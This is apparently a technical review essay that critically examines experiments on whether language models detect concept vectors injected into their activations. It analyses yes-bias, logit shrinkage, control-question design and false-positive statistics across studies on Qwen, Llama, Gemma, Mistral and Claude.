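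The ambiguous questions provide better evidence. A question at 50% is the most sensitive to a push toward yes, and 4.4 logits would take it to about 99%. These six moved by less than 10 points on average, which is about 0.4 logits for a question that starts at 50%. An average of 50% could hide very firm yes and no answers, but Qwen is unlikely to be that sure about all six questions, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. Together with Vogel's more exact figures for the factual questions, this makes a uniform yes-bias an unlikely explanation of the 39.9%.

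The confusing questions leave more doubt. Their correct answer is no, but the model gives yes some probability, which makes them more like the introspection question than the factual controls are. If their average starts at 1% or higher, a rise of 25.8 points corresponds to between 1.1 and 3.6 logits, less than the introspection question's 4.4. But there are only four confusing questions, and the average would also rise by 25 points if one flipped from no to yes and the other three didn't change, so one of them could have moved as far as the introspection question. The researchers suggest that injection interacts with uncertainty, and they acknowledge that a generic disturbance or yes-bias could explain part of these shifts. A better comparison would use many unrelated questions that start at the same Yes–No logit difference as the introspection question.

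### Random noise of equal size

The researchers also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size at each layer, changing nothing else. Across 16 of the prompts, noise raised yes on the introspection question by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The one clear exception was a prompt on which noise added 10.9 points and concept vectors added 45.1.

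So the size of the disturbance is not what matters, which is evidence against the idea that any large injection blurs the model's answers. It is much weaker evidence against the linear confound. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any fixed direction, so noise would have almost no component along a direction that promotes yes. The concept vectors might all have such a component, because *Latent Introspection* derives each one from the contrast between thinking about a particular concept and thinking about anything. All nine may therefore share a component for having a definite topic in mind. If that component favours yes on questions about injected thoughts, every concept vector will push the model towards yes, while noise almost never will.

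The noise result also weakens the claim that the model detects injections regardless of their content. Random noise is at least as foreign to the conversation as a vector for cats, so a model that monitored itself for foreign activity should react to both, unless the layers between the injection and the monitoring damp the noise. Opus 4.1 did sometimes claim to detect random vectors, but only when they were large.

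### Other wordings and other models

Changing the description of the intervention changes the results greatly. In one version, Qwen is told only that the researcher can make a concept "more salient" and is asked whether some concept seems particularly salient right now. With this wording and no document, injection raised yes by 36.2 points. The researchers concede that the model could answer this question from the ordinary effect of the vector, because an injected concept is salient whether or not the model detects the injection.

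Llama 3.3 70B differed again, because injection raised its yes rate when that rate started low and lowered it when it started high. With the accurate description and no document, injection raised the yes rate by 50.5 points. With the document about transformers, the model said yes 97% of the time without injection, and its reported accuracy was 37.9%. Accuracy here is the average of the yes rate with injection and the no rate without it, which implies that the model said yes about 73% of the time with injection. A shift toward uncertainty predicts this fall, while detection and a general yes-bias do not. But a shift toward uncertainty doesn't explain every case, because in Qwen-32B a document of poetic text about attention gave a baseline yes rate of about 50%, and injection lowered it.

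*Latent Introspection* includes another test in which a bias toward yes doesn't help the model. The prompt lists the nine concepts and "no injection" in random order, and the model must answer with a number. The researchers read the model's scores for the digits two layers before the end and excluded the "no injection" option. Across the 24 prompts, the scores carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept the researchers had injected. With the accurate description and the document about transformers, they carried 1.05 bits. In that case, the scores identified programming 99.7% of the time and truth 95.6%, but cats only 0.4%, although Vogel had obtained a majority of yes answers by injecting a cat vector with a similar prompt.

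Neither yes-bias nor random noise can explain how the scores distinguish the concepts. But an injected concept that persists in the cache could explain this, even if the model never registers that the concept came from outside. The scores carried the most information about the concept under prompts where detection was no better than chance. The researchers accept this limit and claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting", meaning that the model's responses and internal states carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one. They add that a signal that something is unusual, combined with the persistence of the concept, could produce both results.

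## Unrelated questions scored by logits

Some researchers compare shifts in the Yes–No logit difference instead of counting answers. They usually find that injection shifts it on unrelated questions too, in some models as much as on the introspection question. All these measurements come from open-weight models, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject a vector into Claude.

### Mistral and Gemma

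In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet mainly tested Mistral 22B. The system prompt described a test of whether the model was sensitive to its own activations, and the user asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? Answer only by 'Yes' or 'No'." The injected vector was the difference between the activations for a greeting in capital letters and the same greeting in ordinary type. Godet added it only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The control question was "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

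As the injection grew stronger, the logit difference rose similarly on both questions until the model preferred "yes" on each. Godet then varied the injection layer at a fixed strength, and the logit difference rose and fell in the same pattern on the introspection and arithmetic questions. Qwen and Llama models with as few as half a billion parameters behaved the same way, and random vectors had a similar effect. Godet concluded that in small models the apparent introspection is entirely noise from the injection.

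The match across layers is the most persuasive evidence here. If the yes came from detection, it would be odd for the layers where injection most favors it to be the same layers where injection most favors agreeing that 1+1=3. But Godet used a single control question and judged the similarity of the curves by eye. The plots also show raw logit differences, so the distance between two curves partly reflects how the questions differed before injection. Godet's injection also left the model less to detect than Lindsey's, which covers the question and the whole reply. Godet's covers one token, so the model had no earlier disturbed positions to attend to.

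The drift toward zero that Godet proposes cannot fully explain the curves, because both go past zero. Something must also push the model toward yes, or scatter its answers so widely that some vectors and layers give positive values.

Hasik, a commenter on Godet's post, repeated the test with vectors made using Lindsey's method, mostly in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The two curves again rose together for some concepts but separated for others. At some strengths, the "sandwich" vector flipped the smaller model's introspection answer to yes without changing its control answer. The result for "water" was less clear, as the control answer flipped too. In the larger model, the "bicycle" vector began to raise the curve for the control question one strength step later than the curve for the introspection question.

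A control question that flips to yes only at a higher strength is weak evidence of introspection, because a push toward yes shared by both questions would also flip the firmer "no" later. But in the larger model, the "logic" vector at strength 2 moved the introspection question to yes while the control stayed below its baseline, so the two questions moved in opposite directions. The linear confound predicts equal shifts, and a shift toward uncertainty would raise both, so neither explains this case. Either a prompt-specific yes-bias or detection could explain it.

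Hasik saw such separations more often in the larger model but gives examples rather than a count, so readers cannot tell how typical "logic" is. The search for a mechanism was also inconclusive. When the "sandwich" vector produced a yes, two attention heads (the components that carry information between token positions) attended more strongly to where it was injected. But one of them also did so when "water" flipped the answer to the control question, so its activity is not specific to detection.

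### Equal shifts in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Jain and Sinha first reported introspection in a small model and then found the affirmative bias. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), they ran Lindsey's prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. The model both claimed to detect a thought and named it correctly on 20% of trials, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1. They took this to mean that introspection is not confined to large models. However, 20% was the rate for the best combination of layer, strength and vector type, and the rate over all combinations was 3.3%. They also tested only about ten concepts and sampled at temperature 0, which gives one fixed answer per prompt, so 20% probably means two concepts.

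The revised paper, *Detecting the Disturbance*, adds the logit comparison. The user warns the model that a thought may have been injected at a numbered sentence, shows the sentence, and asks for YES or NO. As a control, Hahami and colleagues kept the injection but asked an unrelated question, such as "Is the Earth flat?" With injection at layer 0, the model's apparent detection accuracy was 97.3%. But the average logit shift was nearly the same for both kinds of question, +3.19 on the introspection question and +3.22 on the controls, and the two shifts correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

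The logit difference for the introspection question started at −3.96, so a shift of +3.19 brings it to −0.77. At that value, NO is still more likely, and the model would answer YES on about 32% of sampled trials. If those averages describe the same setting, 97.3% cannot be the share of injection trials on which the model answers YES. It may instead be the share on which injection raised the logit difference above its baseline, and a general yes-bias would score nearly as high on that measure as detection would.

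A common push would shift every question's score by the same amount, whatever its baseline. The equal shifts therefore point toward a push in this model rather than a shift toward uncertainty, unless the control questions also started near −3.96, in which case either could explain them.

The comparison does not fully explain away the original 20%, though, because it does not cover the setting that produced it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports the same correlation for the same model and lists the 40 settings as eight layers and five strengths from 1 to 5. The 20% came from layer 15 at strength 9, which is outside that range, and from a different prompt. Still, it would be surprising if the bias disappeared there.

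### One correlation, two conclusions

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* draws opposite conclusions in two places from a correlation of 0.999. In the main text, the researchers plot the baseline-corrected shift on the introspection question against the shift on the controls. All 40 points lie on the diagonal, and the two shifts differ by an average of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. The researchers conclude that a general push toward yes explains the whole effect.

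Appendix B describes a smaller sweep over three layers and four strengths, with "1+1=3" as the only control. The correlation is again 0.999. The figure −0.006 ± 0.033 also appears again, but here it is the average signal on the control question alone. The appendix concludes from these numbers that the model's yes answers reflect "genuine sensitivity" to the injection.

The main text is right. A correlation shows that two quantities rise and fall together, but not how large they are. The correlation could be 1 even if the introspection question always moved twice as far as the control, or always five logits further. The evidence for the bias is that the points lie on the diagonal, so the introspection question never moves noticeably further than the control.

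The appendix's conclusion requires the control's score to stay constant while the introspection question's score changes. A nearly perfect correlation between the two is odd evidence for that. If the control's score barely changed, the correlation could reach 0.999 only if those tiny changes tracked the large ones almost exactly, which would itself suggest a common cause.

The appendix's other number, an average signal near zero, is worse for its argument. The appendix defines the signal as log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No), which equals the Yes–No logit difference because the softmax denominator cancels. It does not mention subtracting a baseline. If none was subtracted, an average near zero would mean that the injected model, on average, favors neither Yes nor No when asked whether 1+1=3. Since the model should firmly answer no, this would be a large shift toward yes, and so evidence of the problem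 that the control was supposed to exclude.

One of the passages very likely contains a mistake, because they give the same value to three decimals, with the same margin, for different quantities from different sweeps. The mistake is more likely in the appendix, because *Detecting the Disturbance* also reports almost equal shifts. The bias shows that this yes/no question cannot reveal the model's ability to detect injections, not that the model lacks it. The same group finds that Llama 3.1 8B can often identify which of several sentences received an injection.

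### Fourteen models

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, extended the comparison to 14 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. He injected vectors for 50 nouns at seven depths and five strengths, for 24,500 combinations in total across the models. Each prompt began with Lindsey's story about a researcher who injects thoughts. The model then had to answer YES or NO to either "Did you detect an injected thought?" or a factual control question such as "Is the Earth flat?" Because the story precedes both kinds of question, the controls would also reveal a bias created by the story alone.

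His introspection score is the baseline-corrected shift on the introspection question minus the shift on the factual questions:

score = Δ(introspection) − Δ(factual)

A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The mean over all models was +0.013 logits and the median −0.032, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean from −0.138 to +0.163. But individual models were far from zero:

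| Model | Introspection score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-1.7B | +4.14 |
| Llama-3B | +3.27 |
| OLMo-7B | −2.79 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.83 |

Sridharan calls the result mixed but largely deflationary, since the average advantage of the introspection question is about zero. The average is a poor guide here because it would be the same whether no model showed an effect or strong effects in opposite directions cancelled out, and the table shows a good deal of cancelling. The confidence interval is also too narrow for a claim about models in general. Four of the 14 scores are so large that an interval treating each model as one observation must extend more than a logit on either side of the mean. The published interval presumably counts every concept as a separate observation.

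He also checked whether the two shifts rise and fall together across layers, strengths and concepts. They do in many models, though less so in Qwen-1.7B, Qwen-32B, Qwen-235B and OLMo-7B. In Qwen-14B, the factual shift accounts for 88% of the variance in the introspection shift. This is suggestive, but some correlation would appear even in a model that detected injections, because a stronger injection would increase both the signal the model detects and the general disturbance.

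The correlation also depended on the depth of the injection. In Qwen-8B it was 0.40 for injections about a seventh of the way through the model and 0.996 near the end. This makes sense because a vector injected near the output has few layers left in which the question could alter its effect, so it moves every answer by nearly the same amount. By that reasoning, the result for Llama 3.1 8B looks peculiar, because the correlation was 0.999 over a range of layers that began at layer 0. Sridharan, who based his design on the Llama experiment, says his results differ slightly.

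### What unequal baselines do to the score

The introspection score subtracts one shift from another, which is a fair comparison if injection adds the same amount to every question. If injection instead shrinks differences toward zero, firmer answers shift more, so the score depends on how firm each answer was before injection.

Without injection, Qwen-32B, for example, has a logit difference of −2.4 on the introspection question and −8.9 on the factual questions. Injection raises these by an average of 0.72 and 3.55, so the score is 0.72 − 3.55 = −2.83. The shifts are 30% and 40% of their baselines. If injection removed 40% of every difference, the shifts would be 0.96 and 3.56, and the score would be −2.60. The unequal baselines could therefore account for nearly all of the negative score.

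With shrinkage alone, if *k* is again the fraction of each difference that remains, the score is

score = (1 − *k*) × (*b*(factual) − *b*(introspection))

where *b* is the difference before injection. For Qwen-32B, the second factor is −8.9 + 2.4 = −6.5. The score can never be positive for this model, however much or little the injection shrinks its answers. It also becomes more negative as the injection gets stronger, and in Qwen-32B it does fall from −2.09 at the lowest strength to −3.56 at the highest. That looks like growing evidence against introspection, but shrinkage that increases from 32% to 55% would produce the same figures.

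Either of two smaller changes in the assumptions could make the score misleading. Under 40% shrinkage, a detector with a modest real signal of 1 logit would still have scored −1.60 in Qwen-32B and looked like a failure. A model with no detection would score about +4 under the same shrinkage if its introspection answer were ten logits firmer than its factual answers. The high scores of Qwen-1.7B and Llama-3B may have arisen this way, so they are evidence of detection only if the models' baselines rule this out.

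The comparison works best where the baselines are close together:

| Model | Baseline, introspection question | Baseline, factual questions | Introspection score | Concepts with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | −15.5 | −17.8 | −0.52 | 18 of 50 |
| Qwen-14B | −25.1 | −25.5 | −0.35 | 19 of 50 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.4 | −8.9 | −2.83 | 0 of 50 |

In Qwen-14B the baselines differ by only 0.4, so shrinkage hardly distorts the score. The introspection question still moved slightly less than the factual ones. Qwen-8B is nearly as fair a test, and shrinkage of about 23% would explain its score. These two models are better evidence against introspection than the average over all 14 models or the large negative score of Qwen-32B.

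Even in Qwen-8B, unequal baselines do not fully explain the results. The "secrecy" vector moved the introspection question by 6.3 logits and the factual questions by 9.2, or 41% and 52% of their average baselines. Some vectors evidently disturb factual answers more than the introspection answer, even relative to the baselines. Concrete nouns such as "satellites" and "oceans" did the opposite and had the highest scores, at +2.45 and +1.52. Since the baselines are the same for every concept, the differences between concepts must come from the vectors. They could reflect detection of some concepts and not others, chance variation among the 50 vectors, or a bias peculiar to the introspection prompt.

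A better score would measure whether the introspection question shifts further than the factual questions predict for its baseline. This requires factual questions with many different baselines, because some combination of push and shrinkage will usually fit just two shifts. In Qwen-32B, for example, shrinkage of 44% with a push of about 0.3 logits toward "no" reproduces both shifts exactly.

### Inverted questions

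Sridharan plotted each question's average shift against its logit difference without injection and found that the questions with the strongest initial no moved furthest toward yes. He inferred that injection makes the model less certain rather than making it favour yes. Lindsey had raised both possibilities for Claude, but his control questions could not distinguish them because the normal answer to all of them was no.

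Sridharan therefore repeated the experiment with questions whose correct answer is "yes" when there is no injection. "Is the Earth flat?" became "Is the Earth round?", and the introspection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" If a model detects injections, its answers should shift toward "no" on the control-trial question and hardly change on the factual one.

The averages for individual models were untidy:

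| Model | Shift on "Was this a control trial?" | Shift on factual questions with the answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-235B | Toward no | Toward no |
| Qwen-14B | Strongly toward yes | Toward no |
| Gemma-1B | Toward yes | Toward yes |
| Mistral-123B | Toward no | Toward yes |

Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B also moved strongly toward no on the factual questions. A pure yes-bias cannot explain this, at least in these models, because an injection that only pushes toward yes would not make a model less likely to agree that the Earth is round. Without the factual questions, Qwen-235B's shift on the control-trial question would look like successful detection, but its answers about ordinary facts moved in the same direction.

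When Sridharan plotted single questions by baseline, most of the disorder disappeared. Large positive differences fell and large negative ones rose, and the same pattern held when he combined the original and inverted questions. The pattern is real, not an artefact of random error in the baseline. Such error would create a downward slope, because the baseline is subtracted to get the shift, but a model's logits for a fixed prompt have essentially no random error.

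Baselines may also explain why injection made Qwen-14B more inclined to say that no injection had taken place, which is the reverse of detection. If the model normally answers NO to the control-trial question as well, shrinkage would move it toward YES. Sridharan suggests that the wording confuses some models because it mentions both a control trial and the absence of an injection.

Mistral-123B fits less well. It moved toward no on the control-trial question, as detection predicts, but toward yes on the factual questions, where shrinkage predicts a move toward no. A common push combined with shrinkage could produce this only if the model were more certain of its answer about the control trial than of its answers to the factual questions, which seems unlikely. The results would also fit a push on the factual questions together with either detection or some bias specific to the control-trial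 question.

Sridharan says that loss of confidence makes the model answer "yes", and that the still-active vector then makes it name the concept, a step he calls "concept leakage". But shrinking the logit difference between "yes" and "no" still leaves "no" more likely. If the yes-minus-no difference starts at −25, removing 80% of it leaves −5, at which the model says "yes" on fewer than one trial in a hundred. The first step therefore requires either a weaker initial preference for "no" or an additional push toward "yes".

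### Asking about the wrong concept

In the mismatch test, Sridharan named a concept in the question, such as "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" He injected the vector for oceans in some trials, and in others the vector for one of the five concepts whose vectors were least similar to it, such as masquerades. A model that can detect which concept was injected into its residual stream should move further toward yes when that concept matches the one in the question.

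The shifts were about the same for matching and mismatched concepts, and none of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two. The sign of the difference varied across concepts roughly as expected by chance.

This is good evidence that these models do not use the identity of the injected concept when they answer the question, but much weaker evidence about whether they detect the injection. A general yes-bias or a shift toward uncertainty would produce similar shifts. Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which a model notices an injection without reliably identifying it, also predicts them if the model takes the question to be about whether anything unusual has happened.

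The question's mention of oceans may also make matching harder, because the model is already representing oceans when the vector is added. Strengthening that concept may stand out less than introducing masquerades would. A mechanism that detects activity foreign to the context could respond more to the mismatched vector, which would offset any preference for the matching one.

Sridharan concludes that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality. The conclusion about metacognitive representation is reasonable for representations of a specific concept, but the one about internality does not follow. Internality requires that the model not learn about its state by reading its own output. Sridharan measures the logits for the first word of the reply, before there is any output to read, so the tested models satisfy internality even if their answers are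 pure bias.

### Steering during the answer

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied to Sridharan's post that his experiment differed from the paper's. Sridharan's code adds the vector at every position after the injection point, including while the model writes its answer, whereas *Latent Introspection* removes it before the question. The researcher attributed most of the noise in Sridharan's logits to the active vector, which brings unrelated disturbances into the residual stream along with the concept. The researcher added that an active vector can make the model name the concept directly, whereas after the vector is removed, the model can name the concept correctly only by using the stored results of the earlier turn.

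The first complaint is reasonable even though Sridharan looked only at the first word. If the vector is present at the position that produces this word, it can directly affect the scores for "Yes" and "No". One of his seven injection depths is the end of the model, where no layers remain to detect the vector, so including that setting can only dilute any sign of detection in the average. Lindsey found an effect only in a narrow range of layers and strengths, and averaging over all settings could hide a similar one.

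Results from the other design look different. In Vogel's experiment with the cat vector and the document about transformers, the control answers were much firmer than the introspection answer but moved less, the reverse of what happened in Qwen-32B. Vogel also used a different Qwen model and a much longer prompt, so the timing of the injection may not explain the difference. A direct test would be to run Sridharan's questions on the same models with the vector removed before the answer, but nobody in the exchange reports doing this.

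Like Sridharan, Lindsey keeps the vector active throughout the model's reply, so the objection that this design confuses detection with disturbance applies as much to the Claude results as to the open-weight ones. It is unknown whether Claude's logits behave the same way.

That question came up under another post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), which reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model never both detected and correctly named a thought in 400 injection trials. The trials used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. The post's author suspects that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks, and told Sridharan that a sample without any Anthropic model could not refute this. Sridharan agreed that his experiments would have to be repeated on Claude. The mismatch test, which the post's author thought would be decisive,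 would mainly show whether Claude uses the identity of the concept. Anthropic would have to publish the logit shifts on both the introspection question and the unrelated ones to show whether Claude's yes depends on detecting an injection at all.

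## Control questions that resemble the introspection question

"Is the Earth flat?" is a weak control because it differs from the introspection question in three ways. It is about geography rather than the model's own state, most researchers ask it without the story about an experimenter who injects thoughts on half of the trials, and models are much surer of the answer. If a model says no under injection, any of these differences could be the reason. The result therefore cannot rule out a prompt-specific yes-bias, which affects only questions worded or framed like the introspection question. The control question in the appendix to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", has the same weaknesses.

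A stricter control keeps the story, the wording and the model's initial tendency to answer "no", and changes only whether "yes" is correct. Sridharan's inverted question about control trials partly meets this standard. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* has the fullest set of such controls, in which Lederman and Mahowald ask about another model, about having hands and about a cow.

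### Another model, hands and a cow

Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors for 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 and 771 other common nouns) into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In Qwen, they tested each concept at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials. They excluded garbled and off-topic replies from the detection rates. Detection peaked at layer 30 in both models, at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. It was lowest at layer 80 in Qwen (3.6%) and layer 70 in Llama (4.3%).

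In the control about another model, the tested model reads a transcript in which a researcher tells another AI model about injected thoughts and asks whether it detects one. The transcript ends before that model replies, and the tested model must judge whether the other model received a thought. The tested model has no evidence for its answer, but when a thought was injected into it, it said yes about the other model as often as about itself at many layers, and more often at some strengths. Lederman and Mahowald interpret this as a prompt-specific bias toward answering yes at those layers.

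The remaining controls copy the structure of the original prompt. In one, the researcher claims to be able to change whether the model has hands it can feel, says the sensation will be present on half of the trials, and asks whether the model has such hands now. Similar prompts cover visual images, touch and seeing the user's face. In the most absurd one, Donald Trump injects thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and the model must say whether he is doing so.

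| Question to Qwen | What it shares with the introspection question | Yes under injection |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | (the introspection question itself) | 53.9% at layer 30 |
| Did this other model receive a thought? | The topic, with the story inside a transcript | As high as for itself at many layers, low at early ones |
| Do you have hands you can feel? | The story, and a claim about the model's own state | 29% at layer 30, strength 6 |
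| Is Trump injecting thoughts into a cow? | The story, and the idea of injecting thoughts | 16.3% at layer 30, strength 6 |
| Do penguins live at the North Pole? | Nothing | 0.1% over all layers and strengths |

Qwen always denied that Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow when there was no injection, but agreed on about one in six coherent trials with injection. Injection had produced almost no such false agreement on the unrelated questions.

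Lederman and Mahowald stress that neither control reaches the detection rate at layer 30, and conclude that the introspection effect there is real. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a later experiment in the same paper found ordinary detection rates of at most 36.6% for layers 20 to 80. They also consider it significant that Qwen more readily affirms an injected thought, which an experimenter can produce, than a sensation of hands.

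But a yes-bias would produce the same ordering, because the model starts closer to answering yes when a claim is more plausible. Suppose the Yes–No logit difference without injection is −6 for the introspection question, −7 for hands and −7.7 for the cow, and injection adds 6.1 to each. The differences become +0.1, −0.9 and −1.6, which give yes rates of 52%, 29% and 17%. The same shift on every question with this framing therefore nearly reproduces all three results. Without injection, all three rates would be below 0.3%, so a few dozen control trials would probably show no difference between them. Excluding this explanation would require the logit differences on the hands and cow questions before and after injection.

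The hands control also has the opposite weakness. A model that detected a change in its own state, and had just read that the researcher might give it the sensation of hands, could reasonably infer that the sensation was the change it had detected. Some of the 29% may therefore come from detection. The cow question avoids this problem because it isn't about the model, but it is so absurd that the model is probably more inclined to answer no from the start. In general, a model that does detect changes in its state could more easily say yes to a control that closely resembles the introspection question.

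Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, to measure how likely each word is at that point. On injection trials where the model denied detecting anything, the ratio of "yes" to "no" probability in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on trials without injection, and an appendix gives far larger factors. On the unrelated questions, injection left this ratio at or below its normal level for most layers. A general yes-bias or a shift toward uncertainty should have raised it. This is good evidence against both in these two models, but a bias confined to the injection story could still explain the difference between the introspection question and the unrelated ones.

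### Why Lederman and Mahowald changed their reading

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the comparison with another model more favourably. At early layers, Qwen claimed to detect thoughts in itself much more often than in the other model. They took this as evidence that Qwen has "direct access", meaning that it draws on its own state instead of inferring an answer from the text.

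The comparison was confounded because the question about the other model came at the end of one long message, while the introspection question came in a short exchange. In follow-up tests on Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald kept the long message with its transcript but changed "another AI model" to "yourself". They tried three versions, one of which told the model to answer from its current internals. At early layers, Qwen said yes about itself roughly as rarely as it had about the other model. The length of the prompt, or perhaps the request to judge a past conversation, seemed to matter more than which model the question was about.

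They then shortened the question about another model. The researcher addresses Qwen by name, says that the thoughts go into "Chat", a separate participant in the conversation, and asks whether Qwen detects a thought in Chat. Qwen said yes far more often than it had with the long transcript, but often still significantly less than when asked about itself. This remaining gap is the best evidence for direct access among these comparisons, since both prompts are short. But Lederman and Mahowald trust it less than they once trusted the original gap, because the results vary so much with wording and because "Chat" is an unfamiliar role for Qwen.

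A result from the earlier version is evidence against a simple bias toward yes. The researchers replaced the other model's "Ok" in the transcript with the concept word, for example "Blood". Without injection, Qwen classified the other model as having received a thought on 58% of trials, which was reasonable because the word was out of place. Injecting the same concept into Qwen at layer 45 lowered the figure to 34%. A bias toward yes on every question about injected thoughts would have raised it. The researchers suggest that when "blood" is active in its residual stream, Qwen no longer treats the word as out of place. Injection can therefore change an answer through the concept it adds, and the direction of the change depends on the text.

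### Choosing the layers afterwards

Lederman and Mahowald found that questions about another model drew many yes answers at some layers, so they concentrated on the layers and strengths where those questions drew few. Selecting settings after seeing the data can make chance differences look like real effects. This is a minor concern here because each combination of layer and strength has up to 821 trials, which puts the standard error below two percentage points.

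The selection criterion is a bigger problem. It uses the long transcript prompt, which also lowered yes answers about Qwen itself at early layers. So few yes answers on that prompt may mean only that injecting at that layer has little effect on long prompts, and injecting there could still bias the model toward yes on short ones. Also, if the bias varies with both layer and wording, a search over 15 layers will probably find some layers where the introspection question gets more yes answers than a given control.

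The hands and cow questions played no part in the selection, so their lower yes rates at layer 30 are a partly independent check. But detection also peaks at layer 30, which favors the introspection question. It would be better to choose the layers using half of the concepts and one set of controls, then test the other half with new controls. The study shows that the introspection question gets more yes answers than several similar questions at some early layers of Qwen, which is much narrower than the claim that Qwen detects injected thoughts.

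Qwen can answer yes even when the vector is not active during its reply. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection at the last token of the user's message. The detection rate hardly changed, although Qwen named the concept correctly much less often. As in Vogel's experiment, the vector could have biased the answer only through its stored effects on earlier tokens.

### What zero false positives can show

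Without injection, Qwen claimed detection on none of 30 trials and Llama on none of 50. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The largest rate that the data do not exclude at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives an upper limit on the false positive rate of 9.5% for 30 trials and 5.8% for 50. Both limits are far below the detection rates at layer 30, but above the lowest detection rate in each model (3.6% and 4.3%). If the actual false positive rate were 3.6%, 30 trials would produce no false positives about a third of the time. Lederman and Mahowald tested whether detection across layers was significantly above zero, but the relevant comparison is with the false positive rate, which they know only roughly. They would need 299 trials without a false positive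 to bring the upper limit below 1%.

Their sampling method makes the zeros even less informative. They sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with a "top-p" setting of 0.8, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 80% of the probability. If the next token must be "yes" or "no", and "no" has at least 80% after the temperature adjustment, the model can never produce "yes". This happens whenever the Yes–No logit difference is below about −0.97, where ordinary sampling would produce "yes" on up to 27% of trials. Running more control trials would not reveal this leaning toward "yes", and the vector would need to raise the logit difference only slightly for "yes" to appear. Macar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without this cut-off, so zero false positives are more informative in their experiments.

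Using the formula also requires control trials that represent the prompts to which the conclusion applies. Macar and colleagues found their zero rate with prompts that numbered the trials from 1 to 10. They also found that some larger numbers made Gemma3-27B falsely claim detection, and that "Trial 30" reliably led it to report an injected thought about apples. The zero rate therefore applies only to numbers 1 to 10. More samples with the same ten numbers would not have revealed the problem, so control trials should also vary details that ought not to matter.

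"Apple" is also the most common wrong answer under injection in Lederman and Mahowald's study. When the models claimed detection but named the wrong concept, Qwen named "apple" 74.8% of the time and Llama 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald think the models fall back on a common, concrete word when they cannot identify what they detected. A yes-bias would also explain the result, because a model that says yes without detecting anything must still name something. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. Gemma's behaviour on "Trial 30" shows that a model can both claim detection and name "apple" with no vector present.

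### Seven wordings

Macar and colleagues tested seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B:

| Wording | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Says that half of the trials have an injection | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Lets the model discuss any concept if it answers no | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Skeptical | Says that only 20% of trials have an injection, and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
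| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalizes naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires a fixed format, "Detection: Yes/No" | Little detection in Gemma, but no such drop in Qwen |
| Hints | Compares an injection to a strong association or a word on the tip of the tongue | More false positives, less detection |
| Unprompted | Does not mention injection, and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | More false positives, less detection |

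The results show that detection does not depend on one exact phrasing, though "Yes" is still the right answer on every injection trial. If injection pushed the model toward the word "Yes", the effect should be easiest to see in the structured version, where the model must choose between "Yes" and "No". In Gemma, detection mostly disappeared in that version, which is some evidence against such a push. However, the rigid format may also make the model more inclined to answer "No", in which case the same push would produce fewer "Yes" answers.

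Changing the dialogue format also had mixed results. Gemma still detected some injections, without false positives, when the researchers removed the speaker roles or had the "user" do the detecting. When they recast the exchange as a story, or as a conversation between Alice and an AI called Bob, the model reported injected thoughts when there were none.

### Irregular text and altered activations

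Even perfectly matched control questions would not show what the model detects. Singh and colleagues address this with trials in which only the text is irregular. In their "gaslight" condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it.

In the first version of the task, the model can report either an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected a fair share of real injections and rarely gave false positives on ordinary control trials. But they also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition, which manipulates the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention of either kind. This version has no option for reporting a manipulated prompt, so a model that noticed the odd instructions could have chosen "injected thought" as the nearest answer.

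The second version therefore adds an option for manipulation of the text. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose the hidden intervention, while Gemma mostly chose no intervention. Qwen reported an intervention of either kind on at most 7.7% of trials and did not distinguish between the two kinds. Llama's result is the most damaging because it had done well with two options. Gemma's is harder to interpret, because once a model mostly answers that nothing happened, its answers are weak evidence of what it was responding to before. The researchers had also selected injection settings and prompt styles that worked in the two-option task, and these may not suit the harder one.

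The yes answers in the gaslight case matter for the dispute about bias because unusual text alone was enough to produce them, with no vector pushing the model toward yes. But the model need not have detected an anomaly to give these answers. When it is instructed to relate everything to a concept, claiming an injected thought about that concept is one way to obey.

Lederman and Mahowald tested a milder irregularity by replacing the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have answered the researcher's introduction with "Bread." Without injection, neither Qwen nor Llama then claimed to detect a thought, so these models evidently do not treat every oddity in the conversation as an injection. However, one stray word is a much weaker manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed, and the gaslight experiment used different models.

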